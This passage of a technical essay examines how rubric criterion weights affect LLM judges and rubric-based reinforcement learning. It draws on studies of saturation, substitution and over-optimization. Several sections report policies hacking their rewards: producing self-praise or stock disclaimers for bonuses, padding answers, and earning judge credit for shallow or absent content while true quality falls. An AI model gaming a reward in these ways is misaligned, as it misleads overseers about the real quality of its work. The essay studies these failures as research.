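| Few items | Two items deserve weights of 9 and 1 but get equal weights | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| One dominant item | Only one of twelve items matters, but all get equal weights | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Wrong sign | One of three equally important items counts in the wrong direction | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Very unequal variances | Two items should count equally, but one has five times the standard deviation of the other | 0.93 | 0.83 |
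| Missing item | The score leaves out one of four equally important items | 0.97 | 0.87 |

Weights matter more when there are few items, because fewer others can compensate for an underweighted one. With ten items, five deserving a weight of 9 and five a weight of 1, the correlation rises from 0.91 to 0.97.

In the second row, the other eleven items carry information about the important one only through their correlation with it.

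Giving an item the wrong sign makes its positive correlations with the other items negative. The error matters less in a long list. If ten items correlate with each other at 0.5 and one is reversed, the total still correlates at 0.98 with the intended total. To catch such criteria, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, discard any criterion that favors responses from a weak model, Llama3-8B, over responses from a stronger one, GPT-4o. They warn that this check can fail where people prefer a shorter or more cautious answer, and they suggest turning it off in those cases.

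Variances matter because a weight only has meaning relative to the range of what it multiplies. Rent deserves a large weight if the flats on offer differ by $1,000 a month and a small one if they differ by $50. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports experiments in which people adjusted their weights too little when the range changed. Yes-or-no criteria avoid this mistake because the step from unmet to met is the same for any set of responses. But their variances can still differ widely. A criterion that half of the responses meet has about five times the standard deviation of one that 99% meet.

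The last condition is the only one that no choice of weights can fix. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to analyze the strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ. When a language model wrote the rubric as a single generic evaluator, the rubric rewarded listing all the companies, and an answer that briefly covered a few famous ones could pass. The rubric had no criterion for admitting that the task is impractical. That criterion appeared when the model wrote separate lists of criteria in the roles of a user, a domain expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist.

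### Weights for rubric criteria

These conditions can arise in rubric scoring before anyone trains on the score, as in the capital-of-France example by Yang and colleagues, where minor criteria outvote the essential one. Their remedy, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting, requires only judgments about which of two criteria matters more:

1. A language model, GPT-4.1 in the main experiments, reads the prompt and the whole rubric. For every pair of criteria it picks the one that should carry more weight, or neither.
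2. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped. If both judgments agree, the winner counts as $\alpha$ times as important as the loser. Otherwise the two count as equal.
3. The ratios fill a matrix with entries $a_{ij}$, the importance of criterion $i$ relative to criterion $j$. The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, the set of positive numbers that satisfies $\sum_j a_{ij} w_j = \lambda w_i$ for the largest possible $\lambda$. The psychologist's old problem of turning comparisons into a scale has this solution in work by Thomas Saaty from 1977.
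4. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the model reviews them all once more. The program keeps the new set only if it is more consistent.

Suppose the model rates the emergency referral as more important than water or formatting, and rates those two equally. With $\alpha = 3$ the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so a reply with only the referral scores higher than a reply with only the other two, 0.6 to 0.4.

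Yang and colleagues tested the method on six sets of response pairs in which the better response was already known. They gave every weighting method the same criteria and the same marks from one judge model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, so that only the weights differed. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the better response scored higher, with ties counted as half.

| Benchmark | What the pairs are like | Equal weights | Model assigns all weights at once | Pairwise comparisons |
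|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | Hard cases with misleading surface features | 77.1 | 77.8 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | Scholarly answers that people compared | 58.3 | 58.9 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | One correct answer and one with subtle errors | 76.2 | 77.0 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | Subtle differences in content, with style as a distraction | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, Chat-Hard | Chat answers with subtle differences | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.8 |
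| RewardBench 2, Precise-IF | Prompts with exact instructions | 72.0 | 72.3 | 76.2 |

Pairwise weights beat equal weights by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, which removes 7% to 15% of the errors. Asking the model for all the weights at once gained 0.2 points on average and did worse than equal weights on two benchmarks.

Two features of the test may make these gains look larger than they are. Yang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and the threshold for contradictions separately for each benchmark. Equal weights also produce many ties, because responses that meet the same number of criteria get the same score. Unequal weights break most of those ties, which raises accuracy if they do so better than chance, even if they never reverse a result that wasn't tied.

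Accuracy rose substantially between $\alpha = 1$, which is equal weighting, and $\alpha = 2$, then stayed about the same for larger $\alpha$. This resembles McClelland's result that knowing the order of importance gives most of the value.

However, a fixed ratio has a limitation that the averages don't show. If one criterion is essential and the others are equally minor, the essential one gets $\alpha$ times the weight of each of the others. In a rubric with 12 criteria and $\alpha = 3$, it is worth 3 of 14 points, so four minor criteria together outweigh it. For it to outweigh all 11 minor criteria combined, $\alpha$ would have to be above 11.

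### Criteria that overlap

In the other example from Yang and colleagues, an answer that satisfies three overlapping criteria beats one that explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours. Positive correlation does harm here. The weights within the group of three hardly matter, because the criteria nearly always agree, but together they count the same property three times relative to everything else. Experts setting weights by hand can make this worse, since people in experiments gave an objective more total weight when it was listed as several detailed attributes.

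Shen and colleagues reduce such double counting with weights computed from the correlations. They treat each criterion as a noisy vote on which of two responses is better. Let $\mu_k$ be how strongly criterion $k$ tends to favor the better response, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the noise. If $\Sigma$ is the same whichever response is better, the probability that the weighted vote goes wrong is at most

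$$\exp\left(-\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{2\, w^\top \Sigma\, w}\right)$$

The best weights would be proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, but estimating $\mu$ takes labeled preferences, which are usually missing. Assuming instead that no criterion stands out once the correlations are removed gives weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. These are called whitened weights.

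Suppose three criteria correlate at 0.8 with one another and not at all with the rest, and all have the same variance. Each gets 0.62 times the weight of an independent criterion, so together they count as 1.9 independent criteria instead of 3. As the three approach exact duplicates, their total falls toward $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7. With the full inverse matrix, which Beauducel and Kock use, it would fall toward 1. Negative correlations raise the weights, so two criteria that correlate at −0.8 would each get 2.2 times the weight of an independent one.

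Shen and colleagues tested the weights on rubrics that a language model had written and repeatedly refined. The PPE benchmark has about 10,200 pairs of answers that visitors to a chatbot comparison site voted on.

| Judge and benchmark | Equal weights | Model-assigned weights | Whitened weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 70.0 | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o, PPE | 71.2 | 72.6 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | 61.1 | 63.5 | 64.8 |
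| Llama 3.1 405B, PPE | 68.2 | 69.7 | 70.9 |

Whitening gained 2.5 to 3.7 points over equal weights. The PPE results are better evidence than the JudgeBench figures, which come from 350 pairs, so 3.3 points is about a dozen pairs. Yang and colleagues tried whitened weights on their six benchmarks and found an average gain of 1.7 points, compared with 2.6 for their own method.

Shen and colleagues justify estimating $\Sigma$ from unlabeled responses by calling it "an intrinsic property of the rubric set". That is doubtful, because correlations also depend on which responses are sampled. The covariance of the raw marks also includes agreement between two criteria that arises because both track quality, and whitening penalizes that agreement along with the redundancy.

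Fu and colleagues take the opposite view of overlap. They delete a criterion only if its text exactly matches an earlier one, because they treat similar criteria from several roles as a sign of importance. But one language model plays all five roles and can repeat itself for reasons unrelated to importance, so this overlap is less persuasive than agreement among independent experts would be. Their ablations vary the roles rather than the weights, so they don't settle which treatment of overlap is better.

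### How flat the maximum is for rubrics

For scoring finished responses, the weights matter less than the judge or the criteria. With equal weights on JudgeBench, Yang and colleagues got 58.9% accuracy when GPT-4.1-mini marked the criteria and 80.2% when Gemini-3.5-Flash did, a difference of 21 points. Pairwise weights added 1.8 points with GPT-4.1-mini and 2.8 with Gemini-3.5-Flash. Shen and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the same benchmark from 42.9% to 66.8% by letting the model see sample responses before it wrote the criteria.

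The effect of better weights also varied across five judge models and six benchmarks, from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 4.6. In the main comparison, the gain was largest on Precise-IF, where a response can fail by breaking one explicit instruction. One would expect this if a single criterion often decides the judgment.

These benchmarks probably exaggerate the importance of weights in ordinary use. Several consist of pairs their makers chose because the responses are hard to tell apart and the worse one has good style. As with McClelland's non-dominated options, this selection leaves out many of the easy cases, in which one response meets every criterion the other does and at least one more, so any positive weights rank them correctly. On the other hand, accuracy understates how many rankings change. If new weights correct 6% of the pairs and reverse 3% that were right, accuracy rises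 by only 3 points although 9% of the rankings have changed.

On this evidence, the maximum is fairly flat before training, provided that the more important criteria get larger weights. It is still unclear whether experts' weights meet that condition, because Yang and colleagues removed the weights that came with the rubrics and compared equal weighting only with automatic methods. They acknowledge that a language model may not know which criteria matter most in fields such as medicine, and they propose adding comparisons made by experts.

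## Whether training pulls criteria apart

The flatness found before training depends largely on the positive correlation between criteria in ordinary responses. The argument's second premise is that training removes this correlation, which could happen through three processes. Selection on the total score changes which responses remain. Saturation leads so many responses to meet a criterion that it stops varying. Substitution teaches the policy to produce a sign of quality without the quality.

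### Selection on the total

Suppose two items $X$ and $Y$ are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and a developer keeps only the top 1% of responses by the sum $X + Y$. Among the responses kept, the correlation is about −0.55. The derivation uses the sum $S = X + Y$ and the difference $D = X - Y$.

1. The variance of $S$ is $2 + 2(0.5) = 3$ and the variance of $D$ is $2 - 2(0.5) = 1$. Their covariance is zero, which for jointly normal variables means that they are independent.
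2. Because $D$ is independent of $S$, keeping only high sums leaves the variance of $D$ at 1.
3. The cutoff for the top 1% lies 2.326 standard deviations above the mean, and the average winner lies 2.665 above it. The variance of $S$ shrinks to $1 + (2.326)(2.665) - 2.665^2 = 0.097$ of its old value, or 0.29.
4. The covariance of $X$ and $Y$ is a quarter of $\mathrm{var}(S) - \mathrm{var}(D)$, and the variance of each is a quarter of $\mathrm{var}(S) + \mathrm{var}(D)$. Their correlation among the winners is therefore

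$$\frac{0.29 - 1}{0.29 + 1} = -0.55$$

Most winners only just clear the cutoff, so their sums are nearly equal, and a winner with a higher $X$ tends to have a lower $Y$. The criteria were negatively correlated among McClelland's non-dominated options for a similar reason. In the earlier example, where one person scores responses as $X + 2Y$ and the other as $2X + Y$, their scores correlate at 0.93 over all responses but only at 0.45 over the winners.

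Milder selection lowers the correlation between criteria less. Keeping the top tenth gives a correlation of −0.33, and keeping the top half gives 0.04. Picking the best of 8 responses to each prompt gives 0.06, and picking the best of 16 gives about −0.06.

Reinforcement learning does not apply a cutoff, however. Developers usually penalize drift from the starting model in proportion to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The ideal policy under that penalty multiplies each response's original probability by $\exp(s/\beta)$, where $s$ is the score and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If two items are normally distributed and the score is their sum, this raises both averages and leaves the variances and the correlation unchanged. Such a policy could match the average total of the top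 1% while its items still correlated at 0.5.

Real training only approximates that solution. Still, because of selection, there is good reason to expect negative correlations between criteria in filtered sets, such as the best responses picked for a dataset, but much less reason to expect them across everything a trained policy writes.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes over-optimization, in which a policy earns high scores with poor responses, to rewards that cannot reliably distinguish excellent responses from great ones. If great and excellent responses have nearly equal total scores, a small shift in the criterion weights can change which of them training reinforces.

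### Saturation

A criterion that every response in a group meets adds the same amount to each reward, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group's average, whatever the criterion's weight. *RuACT* (2026) points out that the weight is still part of the total weight that the score is divided by, but that this only rescales the rewards, and GRPO undoes the rescaling when it divides by the group's standard deviation. A criterion that every response fails cancels in the same way.

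During training, the responses to a prompt often all meet a criterion or all fail it. *RuACT* classified 122,768 pairs of a prompt and a criterion by how eight responses were marked, while Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was being trained on medical questions. All eight met the criterion in 35.7% of pairs, and none did in 25.2%. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) found that between 52.3% and 80.5% of criteria got the same verdict for every response in a group. More than half of an expert's weights may therefore have no effect at a given moment in training.

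It is less clear that training causes so many criteria to be met by all or none of the responses. In *RuACT*, the combined share of such criteria stayed between 59% and 61% at every checkpoint shown, so it was already that high early on. Part of this share also comes from chance in small groups, since a criterion that 90% of responses meet will be met by all eight responses in a group 43% of the time.

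Other measurements do show that more criteria are met by every response as training goes on. *RARE* (2026) counted the initial criteria for which all eight responses had received full credit at least once. This cumulative count could only rise, but it rose faster later in training. In *RuACT*, a language model also proposed finer criteria for requirements that every response already met. All eight responses met 43.5% of these finer criteria at first and 54.0% by the end.

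Ordinary rubric training improves performance on hard criteria, not only easy ones. *RISE-RL* (2026) sorted 391 criteria for 16 health questions by how often responses met them at the start. At most a quarter of responses had met each of the 230 hard criteria. Qwen3-4B met 16.1% of these after 100 training steps and 21.1% after 200. At least three quarters of responses had met each of the 100 easy criteria. Qwen3-4B met 78.1% of these after 100 steps, so they were far from saturated as a group.

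A saturated criterion doesn't vary, so it doesn't correlate with anything. This breaks the condition behind the flat maximum effect, but it also means the criterion no longer affects which reply scores higher. Once every reply to the chest-pain message has clear formatting, formatting can't make a reply without the emergency referral score higher than one with it.

A valuable criterion that no response meets is the greater danger. If none of eight replies contains the referral, its weight of 5 has no effect, and training reinforces the replies that mention water or have better formatting. Drawing more responses seldom solves this. *RuACT* reports that, among criteria that all eight responses had failed, 32 further samples from the untrained model included a response that met the criterion in only 17% of cases, and 64 samples in 21%. But the model could usually meet these criteria when prompted.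 In a test on 100 such cases, stating the missing criterion in the prompt raised the share of responses that met it from 1.1% to 91.3%.

Saturated criteria can also hide differences between responses. An independent model judge scored each response from 0 to 1 on how well it met a single criterion. Where all eight responses had received a yes-or-no mark of "met", the judge's scores still differed in 71% of cases. Both thorough and perfunctory answers can be marked "met", so a policy could satisfy criteria with perfunctory ones.

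### Substitution

Criteria presumably correlate in ordinary responses because they share a cause, such as the writer's competence. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe how such relationships break down when someone uses a measure as a target. They distinguish selecting cases by their score from intervening on whatever produces the score. In one of their examples, two school tests correlate partly because some students are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, that shared cause varies less and the correlation between the tests is likely to fall, though the students need not be worse off.

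Of the 100 replies to the chest-pain message in the first section, 50 had clear formatting, 50 had the referral and 40 had both. Training on a reward that counts only formatting might select among these replies, making the formatted ones more likely without changing any of them. It might instead intervene, teaching the policy to add formatting to replies that lacked it, whatever their content.

| | Replies with formatting | Replies with the referral | Correlation | Formatted replies that contain the referral |
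|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 0.60 | 80% |
| Formatted replies become more likely | 75% | 65% | 0.54 | 80% |
| The same, taken further | 95% | 77% | 0.31 | 80% |
| Policy adds formatting to other replies | 75% | 50% | 0.35 | 60% |
| The same, taken further | 95% | 50% | 0.14 | 52% |

When training only makes formatted replies more likely, referrals also become more common even though they are not rewarded, and a formatted reply is as likely to include a referral as before. When the policy instead adds formatting to its replies, referrals stay at 50% and formatting no longer indicates one. The correlation falls in both cases because nearly all replies become formatted, so a lower correlation does not by itself establish substitution.

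Training a language model can keep criteria together or pull them apart. GRPO reinforces whole responses, so rewarding one good feature also favors the good features that come with it. But the update also changes how the model writes in general, so the model can learn to add formatting to content that never had it before.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric‑Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately produced substitution. One judge scored Qwen3-4B's responses against the rubric to give what they call the gold score. A second judge checked only for one irrelevant feature and added half a point when it was present. The features were a choice of words, a format, a tone and self-praise, each tested on medical conversations and on an instruction-following dataset. The bonus works like an extra criterion that is easy to satisfy,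 worthless and heavily weighted.

In six of the eight settings, the policy exploited the bonus. Its reward kept climbing while the gold score leveled off or fell, and these models scored worse on benchmarks in their own field than models trained without the bonus. No exploitation appeared in the other two settings, a tone bonus on the instruction-following data and a format bonus on the medical data. Wang and colleagues suggest that those features were too rare for the policy to discover in the time available.

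They also measured how the irrelevant feature related to good responses in the first 60 steps, before exploitation began. The measure was the odds of the feature among successful responses divided by its odds among unsuccessful ones. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, and tended to begin earlier where this ratio was higher. When good responses already tend to have a feature, training reinforces the feature along with them, and the policy then learns to produce it whether or not the response is good. The positive correlation that makes weights unimportant in a fixed set of responses can therefore lead a policy toward the shortcut.

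This pattern comes from only six runs with one small model. Wang and colleagues calculated the ratio only at the start, so their results show the correlation before exploitation but not how far it fell afterwards.

### Shallow answers and mistaken credit

A policy can gain points without gaining quality in two ways. First, it can meet a criterion with a shallow answer. If the chest-pain rubric asks whether the reply mentions emergency care, a reply about heartburn remedies that ends "or call an ambulance" meets it. Second, the judge can credit something that isn't there, for instance by reading "chest pain can be serious" as advice to go to hospital. A better judge would fix only the second problem, because the shallow answer does meet the criterion.

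The most detailed evidence on both comes from a May 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five passes over 12,519 medical prompts, and separately over 19,806 science prompts. In each field they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, changing only the judge. Qwen wrote 16 responses per prompt.

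To measure mistaken credit, Mahmoud and colleagues evaluated each policy every 25 steps on 300 test prompts per field. Among the criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, they calculated the share, by weight, that all three members of the reference panel rejected. A criterion that even one panel member accepted didn't count as a mistake, so the shares are probably underestimates.

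| Field | Training judge | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 39% at first, 65% at the end |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 63% at first, 75% at the end |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge in medicine, the training reward rose almost to the end. The panel's score for the same responses rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. HealthBench scores rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, HealthBench scores reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed near that level.

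The starting value of 39% reflects GPT-4o-mini's errors in the first few steps, so the rise of 26 points better measures the effect of training. Some of the rise could occur even if the policy never learned to exploit the judge, because a constant rate of wrong credits makes up a growing share of new credits as real improvements run out. The decline on HealthBench, which neither the training judge nor the panel graded, is evidence that the policy also got worse. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points, so exploitation wasn't limited to a small model.

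GPT-5.4 then described why the judge had erred in each of 53,447 wrong credits, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds:

- In 36.0% of cases the criterion asked for several things and the response supplied only some of them. For example, a judge might credit "tells the person to call an ambulance and not to drive" when the reply mentions only the ambulance.
- In 34.6% the judge treated something implied as though the response had stated it.
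- In 29.4% the match was too loose, as when a judge accepts "see your doctor this week" for emergency care.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy seems to have produced more of the responses that already fooled the judge rather than finding new ways to fool it. As more responses that fail a criterion get credit for it, Fan and colleagues' gain shrinks, and the criterion's stated weight has less effect on real behavior.

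Mahmoud and colleagues also found that the panel scored the untrained model at 0.75 on the medical rubrics when the criteria were in its prompt and 0.25 when they were not. The policy trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38. As in *RuACT*, the model could satisfy most criteria when it was given them. They used this to build a warning signal that needs no outside judge. It measures how much less probability the policy assigns to its own rubric-guided responses when the rubric is absent from the prompt. In all four runs this gap narrowed as the panel's score rose, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and it stopped narrowing around the time the panel's score peaked.

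### Higher scores for worse responses

The strong judge rarely gives credit by mistake, so its runs come closer to isolating shallow satisfaction. On 500 medical prompts, the panel compared the final policy trained with this judge to the untrained model, once with the rubric and once without it. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, judges of the same class preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Mahmoud and colleagues' tabulated counts, which exclude ties, give 86.3% and 82.2%. In 304 of the 432 untied comparisons, judges preferred the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it.

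The rubric-free judges also rated both models from 1 to 7 on separate qualities.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training had lengthened responses from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The judges preferred the untrained model partly because their instructions told them to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a response listing many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. Many doctors would agree with that instruction, but it counts against the kind of response that training had produced.

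Quality fell less with a stronger judge. In the ratings that cover all four runs, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, while in science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even in the strong-judge science run, which came closest to parity, the trained model was preferred on only 37.6% of prompts in the rubric-free comparison.

To explain the remaining decline, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria by what they check. Presence-based criteria reward a response for containing something, and absence-based criteria reward it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The table gives each type's share of the total weight and how often responses met its criteria.

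| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| List of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence-based** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Verified correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
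| Something to avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence-based** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Criteria that are easier to meet generally gained more. Responses can meet a disclaimer criterion with one stock sentence, and the share that did so rose by 35 percentage points. The share meeting criteria for specific statements, which require the right fact, rose by 13 points, even though these criteria carry half the weight. Style is the exception, with a gain of only 6 points.

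Rao and Callison-Burch found a different pattern for style in a smaller experiment. They trained a model for 50 steps on about 320 instruction-following prompts, with rubrics of about seven criteria that experts had curated. The average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third of five passes through the data and then declined. Scores for style, phrasing and format rose the most, while some criteria on content and facts remained unmet. Responses did not get steadily longer, so a policy can favor easy criteria without padding its responses. Which criteria are easy to improve evidently depends on the rubric and on what the starting model already does.

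The imbalance between presence and absence comes partly from the weights and partly from missing criteria. Verified correctness has 3.6% of the weight, which an expert could increase. But listing the facts a good answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways an answer could mislead, and changing the weights can't penalize a fault that has no criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest reweighting the criterion types or adding criteria for faults as next steps, but they tested neither.

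On the same prompts from checkpoint to checkpoint, responses met more presence-based criteria as they got longer (a correlation of 0.53) and as they made more factual claims (0.44). As they met more of these criteria, they also made more false claims (0.20), but the proportion of their claims that were false was unrelated to presence-based satisfaction (−0.01). Longer answers contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims. Absence-based satisfaction was unrelated to length.

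The conflict between the rubric and the rubric-free judges was milder on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics and absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. The rubric favored the trained model while the rubric-free judges favored the untrained one in 33% of untied comparisons, compared with 70% on the training rubrics. The overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. This fits the idea that better-balanced expert rubrics are harder to exploit, but the policy had not trained on the HealthBench rubrics, so it had no opportunity to exploit them directly.

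For all of these results, models did all the judging and classifying, and the study did not test expert weights. Each setting had only one training run, and the reported uncertainty covers the choice of test prompts but not the randomness of training. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between presence-heavy rubrics and worse answers as correlational.

### Measuring decorrelation directly

No study appears to have published the correlations among rubric criteria before and after training. Researchers have inferred decorrelation from average scores, chiefly because scores on presence-based criteria rose by 15 points while those on absence-based criteria fell by 2. Averages cannot show whether the correlations fell, because scores on two criteria can rise at very different rates while the same responses still tend to meet both.

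Yazdani and colleagues come closest to reporting a correlation matrix. They fitted a model in which each response has one underlying quality and every criterion becomes more likely to be met as quality rises. This single quality accounted for 72.8% to 85.3% of the statistical dependence between pairs of verdicts, and most of the excess dependence was between similarly worded criteria. They also predicted whether a response met a criterion from its verdicts on the others. Given one response that met the criterion and one that didn't, the prediction ranked them correctly about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

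Criteria are positively dependent within the groups of responses that reinforcement learning uses, though the dependence looks moderate. The main results do not compare it before and after training. The fitted model also assumes that every criterion rises with quality, and substitution would break that assumption.

A direct test could go as follows:

1. Take a few hundred prompts with expert rubrics, and sample at least 64 responses to each from the untrained policy and from several checkpoints. With 8 responses, a correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.3, and with 64 it is about 0.1.
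2. Have the training judge and the reference panel mark each criterion in a separate call. If a judge marks the whole rubric at once, as in the runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, a good impression on one criterion could influence the marks on others and create correlation. They found that separate marking changed agreement with human experts by less than 1.5 points, but did not report its effect on correlations.
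3. Correlate each pair of criteria across responses to the same prompt. Pooling the prompts would mix in their difficulty. When Mahmoud and colleagues pooled theirs, satisfying more of the rubric appeared unrelated to false claims or even to go with fewer of them, which was the reverse of what happened within prompts.
4. For each pair of a cheap and a valuable criterion, record how many of the responses that meet the cheap one also meet the valuable one. In the chest-pain table this share stayed at 80% when training merely favored formatted replies, even near saturation, and fell when the policy added formatting on its own.
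5. Have rubric-free judges rate the same responses, and check how well each criterion predicts those ratings at each checkpoint.

Training logs could already supply part of this data, because the training judge marks every sampled response, of which there were 16 per prompt in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. The panel's marks would be the main expense. If the share in step 4 fell when computed from the panel's marks, the policy would be meeting easy criteria without the valuable ones. If it fell in the panel's marks but held steady in the training judge's, the judge's mistaken credit would be hiding the decline. If it held steady in both while scores rose, the second premise would be false for that rubric and that policy.

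## What a wrong weight costs an optimizer

The argument's third premise is that weights matter once criteria stop being correlated. Whether they do depends on how a policy raises its score. It might pick among responses it already writes, or it might have to divide limited effort among the criteria. The same wrong weight can lose 1% of the value in one situation and most of it in another. In the calculations below, the judge marks every criterion correctly unless noted otherwise, so any loss comes from the weights alone.

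### Picking from a fixed pool

Suppose a developer samples $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest rubric score. Let $V$ be a response's true value, its total under the right weights, and let $S$ be its total under the rubric's weights. Both are standardized and jointly normal, with correlation $r$.

1. Under these assumptions, $V = rS + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$, where $Z$ has mean 0 and is independent of $S$.
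2. Picking the highest $S$ raises its expected value from 0 to $m_n$, the average maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. This is 1.77 for 16 draws and 3.24 for 1,000.
3. The choice has no effect on $Z$, which still averages 0, so the chosen response has an expected true value of $r\,m_n$.
4. Picking by $V$ itself would give $m_n$. The wrong weights therefore lose a share $1-r$ of the possible gain, whatever the size of the pool.

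In the example, ten items deserve weights from 1 to 10 but get equal weights. Gains are measured in standard deviations of true value.

| Correlation between items | $r$ | Gain, best of 16 | Gain, best of 1,000 | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right weights | 1.00 | 1.77 | 3.24 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.74 | 3.20 | 1% |
| 0 | 0.89 | 1.57 | 2.87 | 11% |
| −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.62 | 50% |

Losing the correlation makes the weights matter more, but it doesn't make selection harmful. Even at $r = 0.5$, a larger pool gives a better response. The expected true value of the selected response falls below the pool's average only if $r$ is negative, which could happen if a heavily weighted criterion had the wrong sign.

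The loss from a wrong weight depends on how the criteria correlate in the original pool, before selection reverses that correlation among the winners. Suppose again that $X$ and $Y$ correlate at 0.5 and that the developer keeps the top 1% by $X + Y$, but the true value is $X + 2Y$. The winners' true value averages 2.62 standard deviations above the pool's mean, compared with 2.67 if the developer had selected by $X + 2Y$. The loss is under 2%, even though $X$ and $Y$ correlate at −0.55 among the winners. The weights would matter much more in a second round of selection among those winners.

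El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied how quickly a measure stops tracking a goal when someone selects on it. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. With normally distributed errors, the correlation between measure and goal among the selected options falls to zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. By their rule of thumb, a measure that correlates with the goal at $r = 0.99$ remains useful until selection is stricter than about one in 50 billion.

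Their main results assume that the error is independent of the goal, which is rarely true of a wrong weight. A rubric that gives formatting too much weight overrates formatted replies, which may also be better than average. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption for normal variables. As long as the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal still rises in proportion to the selection threshold, while its correlation with the measure among the selected items goes to zero, a result they call benign.

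The same arithmetic applies to training with a penalty for drift. If scores are normal, a policy that favors high-scoring responses in the ideal way described earlier raises the average score by $\delta$ standard deviations at a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\delta^2/2$. With a divergence budget of $K$, the score can rise by $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations and the true value by $r\sqrt{2K}$. With a budget of 2 and $r = 0.99$, the score can rise by 2 standard deviations and the true value by 1.98.

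Evidence from language models supports the normal pool as a description of some kinds of optimization. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward and trained smaller models to predict its preferences. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The true reward gained by optimizing against a small model grew roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the small model. This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation and matches what one would expect from choosing among independent normal draws with noisy information.

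Their plateau at $\log M$ comes from limited data, and a fixed wrong weight does not produce one. They also optimized only by picking the best of several responses or by shifting probability toward better ones. Both methods favor responses the original model could already write, so the experiment provides little evidence about a policy that learns to add formatting to replies that never had it.

### When a few errors are enormous

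Extreme errors are very rare under a normal distribution. The results change under a heavy-tailed distribution, where the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, model the reward as true value plus an independent error. If the error is light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, ever stricter selection on the reward raises the expected true value without limit. If the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed compared with the true value, the expected true value returns to that of an unselected response, because the highest rewards come almost entirely from error. This can happen even with a penalty for drift from the original policy, since a response that scores a million points, written once in 100,000 replies, adds 10 points to the average reward while hardly changing the policy.

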